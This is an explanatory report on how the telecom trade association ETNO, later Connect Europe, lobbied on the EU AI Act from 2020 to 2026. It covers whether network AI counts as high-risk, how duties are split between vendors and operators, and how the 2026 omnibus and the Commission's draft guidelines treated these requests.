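# ETNO's lobbying positions on the EU AI Act, from negotiation to simplification

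## Who ETNO is, what the AI Act does, and which papers set out its position

ETNO, the European Telecommunications Network Operators' Association, is the Brussels trade association of Europe's large telecom operators. It was founded in 1992 and renamed itself Connect Europe in September 2024. The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. It concerns telecom operators because they use AI in their own networks, for example to plan capacity, manage traffic and detect fraud, and because they sell AI services to other companies.

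ETNO began commenting on EU plans for AI before the European Commission, the EU's executive, had drafted a law. From 2021 it commented mostly in joint papers with the GSMA, the worldwide association of mobile operators. Many of their requests concern whether AI used to run telecom networks counts as high-risk, which company in the supply chain carries which duties, and when the high-risk rules should start.

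### The association

Full members are companies that are based in Europe and offer communications networks and services there, according to Connect Europe's *Membership services*. They can come from outside the EU. The board, as listed in *Executive Board*, includes managers from BT, Swisscom and Telenor, whose home countries are not in the EU, as well as from Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Telefónica and TIM. Most of these managers run regulatory or European affairs at their companies. The board meets monthly and decides on policy papers and advocacy strategy, while working groups of operators shape the positions.

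According to Connect Europe's *Who we are*, the association's members connect more than 270 million Europeans and account for more than 70% of all telecom investment in Europe. Both figures also appear in the association's *Policy Paper on the Digital Networks Act*, a 2026 paper on a proposed telecom law. Connect Europe's *Members and observers* gives a workforce of around 600,000, but that number was already on ETNO's old website and may be out of date. Digital Watch's *European Telecommunications Network Operators' Association* lists an earlier count of 50 members and observers in 35 countries.

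The GSMA's European branch is broader than ETNO. By the GSMA's own figures, it represents more than 200 mobile operators with 730 million subscribers in Europe and the Commonwealth of Independent States. Some companies, such as Orange and Deutsche Telekom, belong to both groups, so a joint paper represents more operators than an ETNO paper alone but does not amount to two independent opinions.

ETNO became Connect Europe on 9 September 2024. Connect Europe (2024) attributed the change to fast-moving telecom technology and markets and to a growing membership, which by then included the cable group Liberty Global. The trade-press article *SEO be damned, as ETNO rebrands to Connect Europe* interpreted it as an attempt to broaden the association's appeal and speak for a wider audience. The association remained the same legal entity and kept its members and its place in the EU Transparency Register,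 the public list of organisations that lobby the EU institutions, where it has been registered since 2009 under the number 08957111909-85.

ETNO's members also lobby in their own names. Deutsche Telekom declared EU lobbying costs of between €1.75 million and €2 million for 2023 and the equivalent of 5.6 full-time lobbyists. LobbyFacts' *Deutsche Telekom* counts 136 high-level meetings with the Commission up to December 2024. Lobbyists declare their own costs and staff numbers, and the campaign group LobbyControl complains in *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) that the register has too few staff to verify such figures. It found that at least 16 of 189 declarations of €1 million or more looked implausibly high.

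### The AI Act in outline

The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a small number of practices, such as certain forms of social scoring. It permits high-risk systems under strict duties, including risk management, technical documentation, logging, human oversight and a conformity assessment before sale. For some other systems, such as chatbots, it requires only that people know they are dealing with a machine. Most remaining AI carries few or no new duties. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT.

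For telecom operators nearly everything turns on the high-risk class, and a system can enter it by two routes:

- **Annex I, products.** This annex lists existing EU product laws, including those on machinery, medical devices and radio equipment. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law demands an assessment by an outside body.
- **Annex III, uses.** This annex lists sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure. In critical infrastructure, which since the final text has included critical digital infrastructure, only AI that serves as a safety component counts. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property.

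Under the second route, a provider may treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task.

The early papers use different annex numbering. In the Commission's 2021 proposal, Annex I listed AI techniques that helped define AI, and Annex II listed the product laws. A 2021 complaint about "Annex I" is therefore about the definition of AI, not radio equipment.

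The Act divides duties mainly between the provider, who develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it professionally. The 2021 proposal called the deployer the "user". If an equipment maker sells a telecom operator software that reroutes traffic, the maker is the provider and the operator is the deployer. If the operator puts its own brand on a system and sells it to a hospital, it becomes a provider, which carries more obligations. Much of ETNO's argument has been about where the line between the two falls.

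Since the legal duties are general ("appropriate" accuracy, "sufficient" transparency), companies look to harmonised standards for the detail. The European standards bodies write these at the Commission's request. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Without them, companies have to work out for themselves what compliance means. Delays to the standards later became the industry's main argument for postponing the high-risk rules.

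The Commission proposes EU laws, and the elected Parliament and the Council of national ministers must then agree on a text. The Commission published a White Paper, a consultation document, in February 2020 and its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. According to ETSI, the European telecom standards institute, a Council draft of 11 November 2022 added critical digital infrastructure to the list of high-risk uses. The Council settled its position that December, and Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. The two reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties phased in over the following years.

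The Annex III rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. According to the trade outlet Capacity, the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 to delay the high-risk rules, with the Annex III rules applying by December 2027 at the latest. That proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, led to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026. In Brussels, an omnibus is a single package that changes several laws or many provisions at once.

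### The papers

The association's public position on the Act is spread over six years and two names:

- **June 2020:** ETNO, writing alone, replied to the Commission's consultation in *European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020).
- **November 2021:** ETNO and the GSMA went through the proposed law by title and article in the *ETNO-GSMA position paper on European Commission proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, which ETNO's *Position papers* dates to 5 November.
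- **2022:** The GSMA's web page for the same paper, *GSMA-ETNO position paper on European Commission proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), links to a file labelled as a 2022 update, whose text was unavailable.
- **February 2023:** GSMA and ETNO (2023) replied to a draft report on AI in telecoms by BEREC, the body that brings together Europe's national telecom regulators.
- **October 2025:** Connect Europe and the GSMA (2025) sent the Commission their wishes for the coming omnibus, most of them about privacy, data and cybersecurity law, with the AI Act at the end.
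- **November 2025:** On the day the Commission published its proposals, the associations issued a short statement, *Telecoms industry backs the Digital Omnibus as a first step* (2025), and called the planned delay "sensible".
- **December 2025:** Connect Europe and the GSMA (2025) devoted a paper to the AI omnibus alone, chiefly to its timetable.

Two later papers relate less directly to the AI Act. On 29 April 2026, GSMA and Connect Europe (2026) commented on the general Digital Omnibus, a separate proposal from the one on AI. They also answered the Commission's Digital Fitness Check, a review of how EU digital laws work together. The associations may have filed other replies, for instance to the Commission's 2025 consultation on how to classify high-risk systems.

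The missing 2022 update may well contain the associations' first response to the idea of treating network AI as high-risk, which the Council's draft took up that year. The November 2021 paper does not discuss critical digital infrastructure, which was not yet in the proposal. By February 2023 the associations were telling BEREC that they opposed treating network AI as high-risk as a rule. The list also includes nothing from the second half of 2023, when Parliament and Council negotiated the final wording.

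### What such papers can and cannot show

ETNO described its position papers as its member companies' views, addressed to EU decision-makers, national governments and the general public. The papers are the best evidence of what the association publicly asked for on a given date. They are also negotiated texts. An operator that builds its own AI and one that buys it all from vendors have different interests in how the law divides the duties, but the published papers would not show any disagreement between them in a working group.

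The papers also do not record conversations. LobbyControl lists face-to-face meetings, exclusive events and commissioned studies among the usual methods of corporate lobbyists. It also counted 138 participants at five "reality check" workshops that the Commission held while preparing the omnibus, of which 114 were companies and 9 were civil society organisations. Some of this lobbying has become easier to trace since early 2025, when the Commission began publishing minutes of lobby meetings and widened disclosure from 400 top officials to around 1,500. Euronews (2025) noted, however, that the value of the change depends on how much the minutes reveal. Parliament's meetings are harder to trace. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear* explains that members log the same organisation under different names, so nobody can consistently match their meetings with the register.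 ETNO's meetings are presumably even harder to trace because it changed its name in 2024.

Lobbying's influence is the hardest thing to establish. LobbyControl and its partner Corporate Europe Observatory point out that the omnibus closely mirrors demands from large technology companies, and they treat the similarity as a sign that lobbying worked. It may have worked, but similarity alone is weak evidence. For example, when Connect Europe and the GSMA asked in December 2025 for a full year between finished standards and binding rules, they described the request as in line with what the Commission had earlier considered and with "the calls of many stakeholders". If the Commission later grants it, no one could tell from the text of the law whose request made a difference, or whether any did.

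### ETNO's stance in 2020

The White Paper covered both promoting AI in Europe and regulating it, and ETNO thought the part on promotion did not go far enough. ETNO wanted more public and private investment, large EU-funded projects and the use of public procurement. It noted that the plan left out procurement, although public spending makes up nearly half of the EU's GDP. To support this, it cited patent counts from the consultancy Analysys Mason and warned that the United States and parts of Asia were outspending Europe.

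ETNO supported a risk-based law. It accepted human oversight for high-risk uses and agreed that high-risk AI, including AI developed outside Europe, should pass a conformity assessment before sale. It called biometric identification in public spaces "highly problematic" and asked legislators, if they allowed it at all, to always class it as high-risk.

ETNO's support came with conditions, most of them meant to keep the scope of regulation narrow. It considered the White Paper's definition of AI so broad that it could cover any piece of software, and preferred the one drawn up by the Commission's expert group. It wanted the Commission to check existing law for gaps before writing new law. In its remarks on safety and liability, it recommended that legislators avoid AI-specific rules altogether and rely on general rules that apply to any technology. The paper does not fully reconcile this with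 its support for mandatory checks that apply only to high-risk AI. ETNO also argued that authorities should be able to see an AI system's results and decisions, but should inspect its algorithms and data models only where public health or national security was at stake.

ETNO had already raised two of the later disputes in outline. It invoked the "polluter pays principle" to argue that obligations should fall on those best placed to bear them, especially technology developers, so that the last company in the chain would not be solely liable. It also asked whether an operator selling hospitals a connection with AI-managed quality would itself be in a high-risk sector. It proposed counting only harm that the AI system poses directly, reasoning that otherwise the same component would change its legal class depending on where a customer installed it.

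ETNO's public position on how to define high-risk AI changed. The White Paper would have made AI high-risk only if both the sector and the particular use were risky. In 2020 ETNO called this double test "very sensible" and said the list of sectors provided regulatory certainty. The Commission's 2021 proposal replaced the general sector test with a list of specific uses, and ETNO and the GSMA welcomed that as more targeted, again citing legal certainty. The GSMA's co-authorship may explain some of the difference. A simpler reading is that the associations were responding each time to the current draft. A year later, the Council's draft added their members' networks to the list.

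## Should AI used to run telecom networks count as high-risk?

Annex III of the Commission's 2021 proposal listed safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not digital networks. ETNO and the GSMA therefore discussed the high-risk class in general terms in their paper of 5 November 2021. They wanted legislators to consider a system's context, intended purpose and potential harm before treating an application in an Annex III area as high-risk. They argued that a recruitment chatbot that only gives applicants information differs from one that makes hiring decisions by itself. They also suggested considering a system's methods and transparency, since self-learning systems could pose more risk than predictive statistics.

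### How networks got onto the list

The Council's draft included digital infrastructure within three weeks of that paper, a year before the November 2022 draft that ETSI cites. Slovenia, which then chaired the Council's work, extended Annex III to digital infrastructure and environmental protection after 18 member states had sent written comments. Its progress report of 22 November 2021, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), records both additions but gives no reason for either.

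The first wording covered AI intended "to control or as safety components of digital infrastructure", according to the law firm summary *Council Publishes Proposed Amendments to Draft AI Regulation* by McCann FitzGerald. This could have included much of what operators automate, because software that steers traffic through a network controls it even if it has no safety function. The final Act covers only safety components. The Council also narrowed the area to *critical* digital infrastructure, which Biztoolcase's *EU common position on AI set of rules* lists among the additions in the Council's position of December 2022.

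In a February 2023 response, while the AI Act was still being negotiated, GSMA and ETNO called the six uses of AI in telecoms that BEREC had described "fundamentally low risk". Most of the six optimise network performance, and the associations saw no danger in them to users' safety or fundamental rights. They added that people often supervise these tools and that telecom law already covers the security and integrity of networks. For these reasons, they opposed high-risk status for such systems "as a rule".

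The six examples are reasonable evidence of what operators were doing in 2023, and the associations wrote that the examples reflected the situation at the time. They are weaker evidence about later systems with more power to reconfigure a network on their own. "As a rule" also allows for exceptions, but the associations named none.

### The case for including networks

The case for including networks starts with the number of people who depend on them. The Act covers critical infrastructure because a failure could endanger life and health on a large scale and disrupt social and economic activity, according to Recital 55 in its preamble. A fault in a national network could cut off thousands of callers at once, including people who need an ambulance. Even software designed to improve efficiency could cause such a fault if it can switch off equipment or move traffic.

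Other parts of the high-risk rules support this argument. Annex III separately covers AI that classifies emergency calls or dispatches first responders. It would be odd to regulate that software but not software that could stop the calls from arriving. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat one road traffic control system as high-risk partly because a malfunction could obstruct ambulances. A network fault could also delay an ambulance by blocking the call for it.

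Making high-risk status depend on context can also create problems. In October 2022 the Council's draft exempted AI whose output was "purely accessory" to a human decision. Estonia objected in the Council of the European Union's *MEMBER STATE comments on first part of third compromise proposal on AIA*. It argued that providers often cannot know how customers will use a system, and that an ambiguous exemption would be interpreted differently and weaken compliance. A provider might also write into its contracts that customers may use the system only in an accessory way, and so escape its duties even if customers used it differently. Estonia was not discussing telecoms, but the same problem could arise there if an equipment maker sold traffic software as an advisory tool and operators then let it act automatically.

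Estonia also opposed counting a system's benefits when the Commission decides whether to add it to the high-risk list. On that view, lower energy use or better coverage would not be a reason to leave network AI off the list.

Finally, the Act permits high-risk systems, so wrongly classifying a system as high-risk mainly adds testing and documentation, while wrongly excluding one could leave a danger to the public unchecked. The associations had already argued in their 2021 paper that heavy duties have "chilling effects" and keep useful AI from being deployed at all, but they did not estimate the size of that effect.

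### What the Act covered in 2024

Annex III, point 2, of the final text covers AI intended for use as "safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure", as well as in road traffic and utilities. Under Article 3(14), a system can qualify as a safety component because of either its function or the consequences of its failure.

Recital 55 describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect its physical integrity, or the health and safety of persons and property, but that are "not necessary in order for the system to function". Its two examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres. It adds that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

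The recital describes safety components as parts that a network can run without. This fits poorly with the reason for the rule, because the software a network needs to run is likely to be the software whose failure would affect the most people. The second test in Article 3(14) is not limited to parts the network can run without, so an operator could get different answers from the recital and the article.

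Article 6(3) gives four grounds for exempting an Annex III system. The provider must intend the system to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories;
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
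- prepare for an assessment relevant to an Annex III use.

Systems that profile people cannot use the exemption. The exemption only partly meets the 2021 request that context and purpose should matter, because the European Commission interprets the four conditions narrowly in its draft guidelines and leaves no room for a separate assessment of how dangerous the system is. Human supervision, which the associations had stressed to BEREC, does not by itself remove high-risk status.

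The exemption helps network operators little. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, points out that a system that directly protects infrastructure already does more than these conditions allow. Whether an operator's system counts as high-risk therefore almost always depends on whether it is a safety component.

Providers that use the exemption must also document their assessment and register the system in an EU database. In December 2025 Connect Europe and the GSMA welcomed a proposal to drop registration for these systems. The legislators kept the registration requirement in the AI omnibus and only reduced the information that providers have to submit.

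### Safety and security

The associations continued to press the issue after the 2024 text. In its *Policy Guide* to the Act, published that year, the GSMA wrote that the EU "must ensure use cases specific to mobile network operators are excluded" from the high-risk category. This went further than the earlier papers. In 2021 the associations had wanted classification to depend on a system's purpose and likely harm. An exclusion for operators' own uses would instead depend on the industry, and as worded it would cover even a system that protects people from physical danger.

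By October 2025 the request was again about what a system does. Connect Europe and the GSMA argued that legislators should separate safety from security. Security, in their account, concerns the availability, integrity and confidentiality of networks and data. Safety concerns harm to people and property. They accepted that "safety component" should remain the main criterion, but wanted the law to define it more precisely. Components designed solely to prevent three kinds of harm should not count:

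1. indirect or consequential damage, which does not result directly from a failure or malfunction;
2. non-physical damage, such as moral harm or infringements of rights;
3. damage caused by third parties, including through intermediation services.

Recital 55 already contained the core of this argument. It makes a basic distinction between safety and security by excluding components used solely for cybersecurity from the category of safety components. The associations quoted two other sentences of the recital in a footnote, but not the one with this exclusion. They may have wanted the distinction in a binding article, and they also wanted it to apply clearly to radio equipment, which falls under Annex I.

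The second exclusion, for non-physical damage, was also largely in the law. Article 3(14) refers to health, safety and property, so a system that only guards against infringements of rights would not meet its definition.

The third exclusion goes beyond the recital, which exempts tools that only defend against cyberattacks. A cyberattack is one kind of damage by a third party, but the recital contains no general exception for harm that outsiders cause. A tool can protect people regardless of who or what causes the harm, as a fire alarm does whether a faulty cable or an arsonist started the fire.

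The first exclusion matters most for telecoms, and the recital supports only part of it. Under the recital, safety components must protect "directly", which helps the associations. But the recital also describes a component failure that puts the infrastructure at risk and therefore people too, so some harm that reaches people through the infrastructure counts. Network failures usually hurt people this way, for example when a caller cannot reach an ambulance. If all such harm were "indirect", the exclusion would remove most of the reason for listing telecom networks.

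### What changed in 2026

The AI omnibus changed the definition in July 2026. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps both tests in Article 3(14) but explains the first. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. The provider determines that purpose, according to recital 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The legislators said they made the change because the old definition was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk.

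Article 6 has two new paragraphs on what counts as a safety component. Article 6(1a) excludes a system used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation. Under Article 6(1b), however, such a system is still a safety component if its failure or malfunction "would endanger health and safety". Article 6(1b) does not mention property, so an optimisation tool whose failure would damage only equipment appears to stay outside the high-risk class.

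The law now has a more precise definition, as the associations had asked, and its exclusion of optimisation matches their concern about purely operational AI. But the legislators did not write the three excluded kinds of harm into the articles, and Article 6(1b) could disadvantage operators. The similarities between the law and the associations' requests are poor evidence of their influence, because the definition applies to many industries besides telecoms, and Connect Europe and the GSMA did not repeat their request for it in their December 2025 paper on the AI omnibus.

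The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, before the legislators adopted these changes. In them, it confirms that public telecom networks and services count as critical digital infrastructure, but sets two conditions that narrow the category considerably.

The European Commission would treat an AI system as high-risk under Annex III, point 2, only if a member state has designated the company using it as a "critical entity" under the EU's directive on the resilience of critical services. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one operator and not at another.

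The other requirement is that the system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The Commission lists six ways of doing so, including detecting dangerous conditions, triggering a safe stop and supervising another safety system. Tools that only inform, organise or optimise do not qualify. The Commission's examples of AI that is not high-risk include systems that manage trouble tickets, optimise the network or predict its load. The associations had called similar uses low-risk in 2023.

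The Commission also excludes components designed solely to prevent non-physical harm or damage by third parties, in wording very close to two of the three exclusions the associations had requested seven months earlier. It does not include the third, for indirect damage, but because it requires *direct* protection, the effect may be much the same.

The draft is not entirely consistent. McCann FitzGerald notes that the Commission counts AI for guarding the perimeter of electricity infrastructure as high-risk, but perimeters are usually guarded to stop third parties. The draft is also unclear on predictive maintenance, which telecom operators use too. The Commission's six safety functions include detecting maintenance needs that could lead to physical harm if unmet, yet it does not count predictive maintenance tools for roads and gas pipelines as high-risk, reasoning that other safeguards exist.

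More importantly, the draft is narrower than Recital 55, which covers systems that directly protect infrastructure *or* people's health and safety. The draft covers only those that protect the infrastructure. The Commission may revise this because it must now also take account of Article 6(1b). Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission acknowledges in the *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

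### Four systems at one operator

Suppose a telecom operator designated as a critical entity uses AI to save energy, detect intruders in its computer systems, control the fire alarm in a data centre and reroute traffic when part of the network fails.

An energy optimisation system puts radio equipment to sleep when few people are using it. Its purpose is efficiency, so it does not meet the first test in Article 3(14), and Article 6(1a) excludes it as long as it has no safety role. The Commission's examples of network optimisation support the same conclusion. The operator should still check what happens if the system makes a mistake. If it could switch off the only mast serving a remote valley, someone there might be unable to call for help, and Article 6(1b) would become relevant.

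An intrusion detection system that only looks for unauthorised access is not high-risk, because Recital 55 excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The draft guidelines give almost the same example. The system could become high-risk if the operator also used it for something else, for instance to shut down overheating equipment, because it would then no longer serve cybersecurity alone.

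The fire-alarm control system is high-risk because its purpose is to protect people and property from fire. Both Recital 55 and the draft guidelines use fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres as an example. According to the Commission, none of the Article 6(3) exemptions applies. If the operator were not a critical entity, the same alarm would fall outside Annex III, point 2, on the Commission's reading, even though a fire would be just as dangerous to the staff.

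**Automatic rerouting** is the hardest of the four to classify, and the draft guidelines contain no example like it. Under the Commission's draft it would probably not be high-risk, because it keeps a service available but does not protect cables, masts or buildings from physical damage. The Commission also writes about a tool that analyses road traffic, saying that an effect on the availability of services does not make a system inherently responsible for harm. But that tool offers information, while a rerouting system takes action itself. In that respect, rerouting is more like the AI that adjusts traffic lights, which the Commission counts as high-risk.

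The answer is less certain under the amended Act than under the draft. If the provider markets the system for keeping emergency calls working, its intended purpose arguably includes reducing a risk to health, which would satisfy the first test. Article 6(1b) still applies if the provider markets it only as automation. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, states that "the mere consequences of a malfunction" can make a system a safety component.

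The type of failure matters. If the system does nothing during an outage, the original fault has cut off the callers and the AI has only failed to help. If the AI sends traffic onto links that cannot carry it, it may turn a local fault into a national one, which comes much closer to a malfunction that "would endanger" people. The operator could reply that callers can often reach emergency services over another network, or that engineers can quickly override the system. The Commission tells companies to consider backups, but it means backups that physically protect the infrastructure.

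Article 6(3) probably would not exempt the system, since it acts on its own and does not prepare or check a human decision. Until the Commission or a court addresses Article 6(1b), an operator cannot safely assume that rerouting is not high-risk. It would need to assess how a malfunction could affect emergency calls and record its reasoning.

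## Who should carry the duties, and how heavy should they be?

A telecom operator can be both the deployer of AI that a vendor built into its network equipment and the provider of systems that it builds or commissions under its own name. It can also be a distributor, a third role defined in the European Commission's *Article 3*, when it resells a vendor's AI system under the vendor's name.

If the law makes vendors responsible, operators benefit when they buy AI but have to do the same work themselves when they provide it. Between 2020 and 2023, ETNO asked for both more responsibility for AI developers and lighter duties on providers. Most of the detailed requests come from its November 2021 joint paper with the GSMA.

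### Why ETNO looked to vendors

In 2020, ETNO illustrated its "polluter pays" argument with a case in which a research institution develops an AI technology, a company builds it into a service, and a government agency uses the service for a high-risk purpose. The institution and the company might not know during development how their work would be used, so ETNO asked how the three would share the duties. It wanted companies to settle responsibility for harm in their contracts. It also suggested that producers of high-risk systems might have to supply and install updates themselves.

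The polluter-pays principle in environmental law makes whoever causes pollution pay for it, while ETNO's test is who is best placed to bear the duties. A developer is usually best placed to fix a faulty model, but the company that decides where to install it may be better placed to prevent harm.

The Commission's 2021 proposal gave providers more duties than users, distributors and importers. ETNO and the GSMA welcomed this, reasoning that often only the provider knows whether a system needs an update and can supply one.

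In February 2023, GSMA and ETNO told BEREC that operators cannot properly test an AI system before using it when vendors push updates on their own schedule. They said operators also depend on vendors' willingness to explain how a model works, which operators need to know to assess its risks. They warned that disputes over liability could follow. Their reply named no vendor or incident, so it is evidence of what worried operators but not of how often these problems occurred.

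The associations argued similarly about the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products. In the *ETNO-GSMA position paper on the Cyber Resilience Act*, they complained that EU rules did not fully cover hardware and software makers, while telecom operators already had strict security duties.

The associations' complaint about vendors fits poorly with their view that network AI should not, as a rule, be high-risk. The Act's main duties to inform buyers apply to high-risk systems. If a network tool is not classed as high-risk, the operator has to get the information through its contract with the vendor, which is what the associations were complaining about.

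### When an operator becomes the provider

The Act deals with shared responsibility mainly in Article 25. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of the following:

- puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk;
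- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The rule on changes of purpose largely resolves ETNO's 2020 question about the research institution. If a customer introduces a high-risk use that the developer never intended, the customer takes on the duties instead of the developer. But that customer may be a telecom operator.

Suppose a vendor sells an AI system that ranks emergency calls by urgency, a high-risk use under Annex III. A telecom operator puts its own brand on the system and sells it to ambulance services. A year later, the operator retrains the system on local calls.

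The operator becomes the provider when it puts its brand on the system, even if it has changed nothing else. The operator and the vendor can allocate the obligations differently by contract, for example by having the vendor maintain the technical documentation. Article 25 does not specify whether such a contract also changes who answers to the authorities. If the vendor had developed the system for the operator from the start, the operator would already be the provider under Article 3.

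The vendor is then no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must still cooperate closely with the operator. It owes the operator:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system complies;
- information about known limitations and ways the system can fail;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The 2024 text already required the vendor to cooperate. The legislators added this list in the AI omnibus and made breaches punishable by fines. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* puts the maximum fine for this class of breach at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. No recital in the omnibus explains the change.

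The list covers much of what operators lacked, according to the associations' comments to BEREC, but an operator can rely on it only if it becomes a provider, not if it simply uses the vendor's system. Article 25 also protects trade secrets, so a vendor may still resist disclosing details of its model.

A vendor can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception would not help the vendor here, because its system was high-risk from the start, but it could matter to an operator that buys ordinary traffic software and gives it a safety role.

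A retrained system needs a new conformity assessment if the retraining is a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. In the example, the vendor carried out the initial assessment, so the operator needs the vendor's documentation to find out whether the assessment covered retraining on local calls.

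If it did not, and the retraining affects the system's accuracy, for instance, the operator must arrange a new assessment. The vendor must still provide the information and access this requires, but Article 25 does not oblige the vendor to correct faults the operator introduced. Even if the operator had kept the vendor's brand, a substantial modification would have made the operator the provider.

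Article 25 also applies when an operator builds a high-risk system from other companies' parts. The operator and each supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the operator needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless they supply general-purpose AI models. ETNO had asked in 2020 for contracts to clarify responsibility, and Article 25 requires them in this case.

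### Reassessment after a change

In 2021, the associations wanted a narrower rule on reassessment, under which a provider would need a new assessment only if a change increased the risks. They argued that retraining normally makes a system more accurate and therefore less risky.

The legislators did not adopt that test. Under the final definition, a change matters if it affects compliance, even if it is an improvement. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives as the reason that EU product law generally treats a substantially modified product as new. The associations' test also has a practical problem, since a provider may not know whether retraining has reduced the risks until someone has assessed the result.

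The associations had also asked for clarity on systems that continue to learn after sale. Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. But the Commission's 2021 proposal already contained this exemption, so the final text gave them little new. More detail may come from the AI Office, the Commission body that helps enforce the Act. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by the Brussels think tank CERRE, the office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and the value chain in June 2026.

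### Distributors, deployers and the people affected

ETNO and the GSMA thought the proposal made distributors do the work of national authorities. They wanted distributors to ask for a certificate of compliance at most, not to assess compliance themselves.

The legislators met this request only in part. Under the final text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 24*, a distributor must verify before sale that the system has the CE marking, a declaration of conformity and instructions for use, and that the provider and any importer have met certain obligations. The distributor does not have to test the system, but must stop selling it if there is reason to believe it does not comply. If the distributor has already sold such a system, it must correct, withdraw or recall it, or make sure another responsible company does. It must also warn the authorities if the system presents a risk.

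These duties protect people who have no contract with the vendor and may not know that AI is involved. If the system ranks a caller's emergency too low, the caller cannot check the system's documentation. The distributor may be the last company able to stop a faulty system before an ambulance service starts using it, and customers may report problems to the distributor first.

A similar argument supports duties on deployers, who must follow the instructions for use, arrange human oversight and monitor how the system works. According to recital 93 of the Act, deployers are best placed to understand how they will use a system in practice, and can identify risks that the developer did not foresee. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI omnibus, adds in recital 9 that harmful biases can result from a deployer's actions. An ambulance service could cause such bias by using a call-ranking system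 in a region whose dialect was missing from the training data.

The associations' own argument that risk depends on context and use supports this view, because deployers often control both. But the complaint to BEREC shows the limits of putting duties on deployers. A deployer can monitor results and stop using a system, but it cannot properly assess a model that the vendor will not explain.

### The definition of AI

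In 2021 ETNO and the GSMA complained that the definition of AI could cover all software, as ETNO had already said about the White Paper. They objected especially to the mention of statistical methods and Bayesian estimation, which updates probabilities as new data arrive, because ordinary data processing uses both. If the law had to mention these methods, the two groups wanted it to cover them only when used automatically to extract decisions from data. They also worried that the Commission could keep extending the list of techniques.

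The final Article 3(1) has no such list. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Dropping the list removed both the wording the associations disliked and the Commission's power to extend it.

The request was only partly met, because the new definition is still broad and does not expressly exclude statistical methods. In its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the European Commission tells companies to assess each system individually and not to apply the definition mechanically, and refers to the need for flexibility as technology develops. The associations had accepted that the law should be future-proof, but they also wanted to know in advance which techniques it covered.

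### Documentation and data

The associations considered the duties for high-risk systems too costly and singled out storing technical documentation for ten years, defining residual risks and keeping logs. They also feared that authorities or assessment bodies might leak trade secrets.

The legislators kept the ten-year rule. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* shows that it also covers documents on quality management and decisions by outside assessment bodies. High-risk systems must also be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the European Commission's *Article 12* gives traceability as the reason. The AI omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, simplify their technical documentation, but large telecom operators do not qualify.

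The associations wanted the law to be more demanding or more exact on two points. They doubted that the minimum logging rules would make deep neural networks' decisions traceable, and asked for more detailed standards. They also wanted protection against attacks that reveal training data. The final Article 15 lists "confidentiality attacks" among the threats providers must address where appropriate.

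The final text on data quality is close to what the associations asked for. The 2021 proposal required data sets to be "free of errors and complete". The associations called this infeasible and asked when a data set would count as complete. The European Commission's *Article 10* now requires data sets to be error-free and complete only "to the best extent possible" and in view of the system's intended purpose. A provider can meet the quality criteria with a combination of data sets. The associations also wanted the law to specify what it meant by bias, and the article does so by referring to effects on health, safety and fundamental rights, and to unlawful discrimination.

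The duty remained despite the softer wording. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* reproduces the legislators' reason for it, which is that good data help a system work safely and keep it from becoming a source of unlawful discrimination. An operator selling recruitment software, for instance, cannot ignore a badly unrepresentative data set just because perfect data do not exist.

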